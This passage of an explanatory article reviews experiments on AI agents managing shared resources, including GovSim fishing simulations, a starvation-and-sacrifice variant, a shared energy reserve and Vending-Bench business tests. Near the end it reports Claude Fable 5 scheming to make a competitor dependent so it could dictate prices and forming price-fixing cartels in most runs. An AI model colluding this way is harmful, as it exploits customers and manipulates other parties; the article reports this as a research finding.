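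The researchers then looked for planning inside the network. A simple decoder could use the network's memory alone to estimate the agent's position 50 to 100 steps in the past or future with better than chance accuracy. That is surprising for an agent with no explicit model, but the decoder recovered the agent's position, not the state of its food supply. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed an extra training task that required the network to output the agent's position relative to its starting point. Removing that task hurt the agent's performance in large arenas but not in small ones.

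This agent manages several resources at once without an explicit model of any of them. It is not yet known whether it has an implicit one. Testing this would require finding an estimate within the agent of how many cows are left in a patch, changing that estimate, and seeing whether the agent goes somewhere else.

### Language models sharing a lake

Researchers can ask a language model directly for a prediction. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Cooperate or Collapse*, using GovSim, a simulation that many later experiments have built on. Five copies of a model share a lake where the fish double each month, up to 100 tons. It works like the automated boat's lake, except that it collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. The agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. From a full lake, they can take a total of 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without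 reducing the next month's stock. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

The experiment tested fifteen models, all now old. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of its runs. Most of the others never did so, and many used up the resource in the first month.

The researchers also gave each model four written tests of 150 problems. For example, if the lake holds 80 tons, the agents can take 40 in total, or 8 each, without reducing the stock. The table shows how much each score accounts for the variation in survival time between models.

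| What the test asks the model to do | Variation in survival time it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Follow the simulation's rules and do simple reasoning about them | 69% |
| Choose a sustainable catch without any group discussion | 92% |
| Work out the sustainable limit, given that everyone takes the same | 76% |
| Work out the limit while judging for itself what the others will take | 82% |

Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group. The scores fit that explanation but don't prove it. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, so a model could score well on arithmetic and survive for unrelated reasons. The best predictor of survival was also the test most like the game, in which the model chooses how much to catch. Even the best models chose a sustainable catch in that test at most 30% of the time.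 GPT-4o's groups survived more often than that, which suggests discussion helped a good deal.

In a more direct test, the researchers gave the agents the prediction. They added a sentence to each agent's memory with the month's limit and a warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. Survival time rose by four months on average.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing experiment and found an even sharper contrast. Without the hint, five copies of GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons each in the first month, which emptied the lake. With it, they took 10 tons each per month for the whole year. This suggests that the model couldn't predict the effect of its catch without the hint, or at least didn't think to. But the hint also gives all five agents the same number to settle on, so it may have helped them coordinate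 too. Two older Llama-2 models destroyed the stock in the first month with or without the hint, so being given the prediction was not enough for them.

Failure typically followed a first catch of more than 70% of the fish, according to Curvo and colleagues, while groups that started below 50% lasted the year. The agents make this first catch before they can talk, so learning from it helps only if enough fish remain for the lake to recover. In groups that mixed two models, GPT-4o-mini again caught too much at first, but cut its catch after agents running the stronger DeepSeek-V3 explained that the lake wouldn't recover. The lake lasted all year in every run with one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents, but in none with three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents. If each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tons and each of the others takes 10, the first catch is 60 tons in the first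 group and 80 in the second.

Piatti and colleagues found 22% more overuse when agents couldn't talk, but it is hard to separate the effects of coordination and prediction in this result, because the same message can serve both. An agent that says "10 tons each, or the lake won't recover" is proposing a deal and passing on a forecast.

Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the problem, in which agents share a house where rubbish piles up and must take out enough of it to keep the place liveable. The mathematics is equivalent to that of fishing the lake. Of the eleven models they tried on both, three lasted the year in every fishing run and eight did so in every rubbish run, so at least some of the fishing failures don't come from an inability to handle the arithmetic. The researchers suggest that loss aversion explains the difference. A simpler explanation is that a model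 that does its fair share of the chores will pass the rubbish test without forecasting anything, whereas one that tries to earn a good living will fail the fishing test.

The basic calculation no longer seems to be much of an obstacle. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), each agent first notes whether its role overlaps with the others' and whether they compete for the same thing, and then makes a plan. In the paper's example, all five agents choose 10 tons in the first month, although nobody has proposed it. But one of them describes the fish as growing logistically, as in the managers' growth curve. With that kind of growth, the lake would support only 5 tons each. The agent chose the right catch even though it misdescribed the lake, so choosing the right catch doesn't prove that an agent has an accurate model of the resource.

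### When the lake can't feed everyone

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses a harder version of the lake experiment to distinguish between knowing a remedy and adopting it. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that falls short uses its savings, and drops out for good when these run out. In some runs the agents can also write laws as short computer programs, preview each law's effects, and vote on it. The table covers eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each.

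| Lake's capacity | Catch it can sustain at the end | What five agents need | Full 12 rounds with no one starving, without laws | The same, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to help when fish are plentiful, though the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake's capacity falls to 65, the group can just survive if it saves enough in the early rounds, but almost every group failed to do so. At a capacity of 56, the lake can't feed all five agents for long, but it can still supply exactly the 28 units that four agents need.

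The agents often saw this. Across all three settings, 17% of the laws they proposed would have removed a member named in the preview, but they passed fewer than 2% of those laws. Rehm therefore attributes the failure mainly to the vote, and an experiment with a fixed ballot supports him. He repeatedly showed models the same removal law with different short notes. A note explaining the shortage barely changed how they voted, while other notes, such as appeals to the community or to self-interest, could move a model's willingness to remove itself from 2.5% to 91%. This suggests that the lack of a forecast was probably not what kept the agents from passing these laws.

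But the vote can't be the whole explanation. When Rehm let one agent pass laws alone in the harshest setting, every removal law took effect, but only 15% of groups avoided starvation. Timing may also matter. All seven groups that first removed someone by round three succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until round six or later. These numbers are small, and groups that were already doing well may have found it easier to legislate early. If the pattern is real, though, some agents recognised the shortage only when it was too late to fix.

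Two other changes in the harshest setting each raised success to 27.5%. The first let the models reason at greater length, and every group that succeeded this way had removed members. The second gave the community a starting treasury of 100 units. The lake supplies 7 units a round less than five agents need, so the treasury could cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. Ten of the 40 groups used it to keep all five members. But the agents could spend the treasury only by passing a law, and 29 groups still failed.

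### An energy reserve without communication

Agents that can't talk to one another have to rely on their own forecasts. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of a model in charge of four households that share an energy reserve. The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours and refills fastest when it is half full. Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours a night and can cover all but 2.75 from its own surplus, so together the four need 11 from the reserve each round. The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity running for as long as possible, and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce what everyone gets later.

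Researchers tested agents running on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, and varied how fast the energy reserve refilled. When the reserve could replace 11 kilowatt-hours or more per round, it stayed healthy. This is little evidence of foresight, because an agent that asked only for what it needed would have done just as well. When the reserve could replace at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours per round, the agents emptied or nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs.

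They could have closed the gap at the start if each household had given up less than 0.5 of its 10 kilowatt-hours. Once the reserve was empty, it stopped refilling, and most of the shortages came in the second half of the game.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain the models' behavior. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four purely selfish households would preserve the reserve if each valued electricity in the next round at 95% of electricity now. At 90%, they would drain it, much as the models did. Over ten rounds, the first rate reduces the value of later electricity to about 60% of its present value, and the second reduces it to about 35%. The models therefore behaved like impatient planners, but this doesn't show that they planned at all. The researchers say that limited planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills, and a failure to coordinate could each produce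 the same result.

The study varied how much the models reasoned. More reasoning greatly reduced the depletion with Gemini, which suggests that its copies had mostly failed to think the problem through. It made no clear difference with the other two models. A next experiment could put one agent in charge of all four households. If it still drained the reserve, poor coordination between agents couldn't be the cause. The experimenters could then ask it each round to forecast the reserve's level after its planned draw, which would show whether it had misjudged its effect or ignored it.

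Agents can also fail for reasons unrelated to these explanations. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated settlement where 25 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 25 units of water per step and a central source supplied about 37. In one run, only three agents survived. A simple program with perfect navigation survived to the end under the same rules, so some of the agents may just have been bad at getting to the water.

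### Running a business on a budget

An agent managing money usually has to spend it to get more. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees, while suppliers may overcharge it or fail to deliver. Its score is the money it has at the end. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 from a start of $500, the best result at the time. Newer models have since replaced it, so that figure doesn't show what agents can do now.

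A final balance can't show why an agent did badly. An agent that runs out of cash in March may have misjudged how much a large order would reduce its balance, predicted this correctly and ordered anyway, or paid a supplier who never delivered. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would have to ask the agent before each large payment what balance it expects, then compare the answer with the actual balance.

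Some of the agents' reasoning does include forecasts. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June 2026, describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The plan relied on a prediction of how its own actions would affect its later income. In a version of the test with several competing businesses, it was the only one of three models to start fixing prices. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. So a model that can talk to its rivals and expects to profit from a deal can coordinate very well, though in these cases at the customers' expense.

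Vending-Bench 2 also charges the agent for the tokens it writes. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports a price of $100 per million output tokens and runs of 60 to 100 million tokens. If both figures are right, a run of 60 million tokens costs the business $6,000, not much less than the $7,204 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had left on average at the end of the year.

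The instructions mention the charge for tokens, so an agent could weigh whether another page of analysis is worth the money. It could also ignore the charge and still make a profit if its sales were good enough. Raising the price of tokens tenfold partway through the year would help show which the agent is doing. An agent that considers the cost of its thinking should start to write less immediately, before its balance falls.
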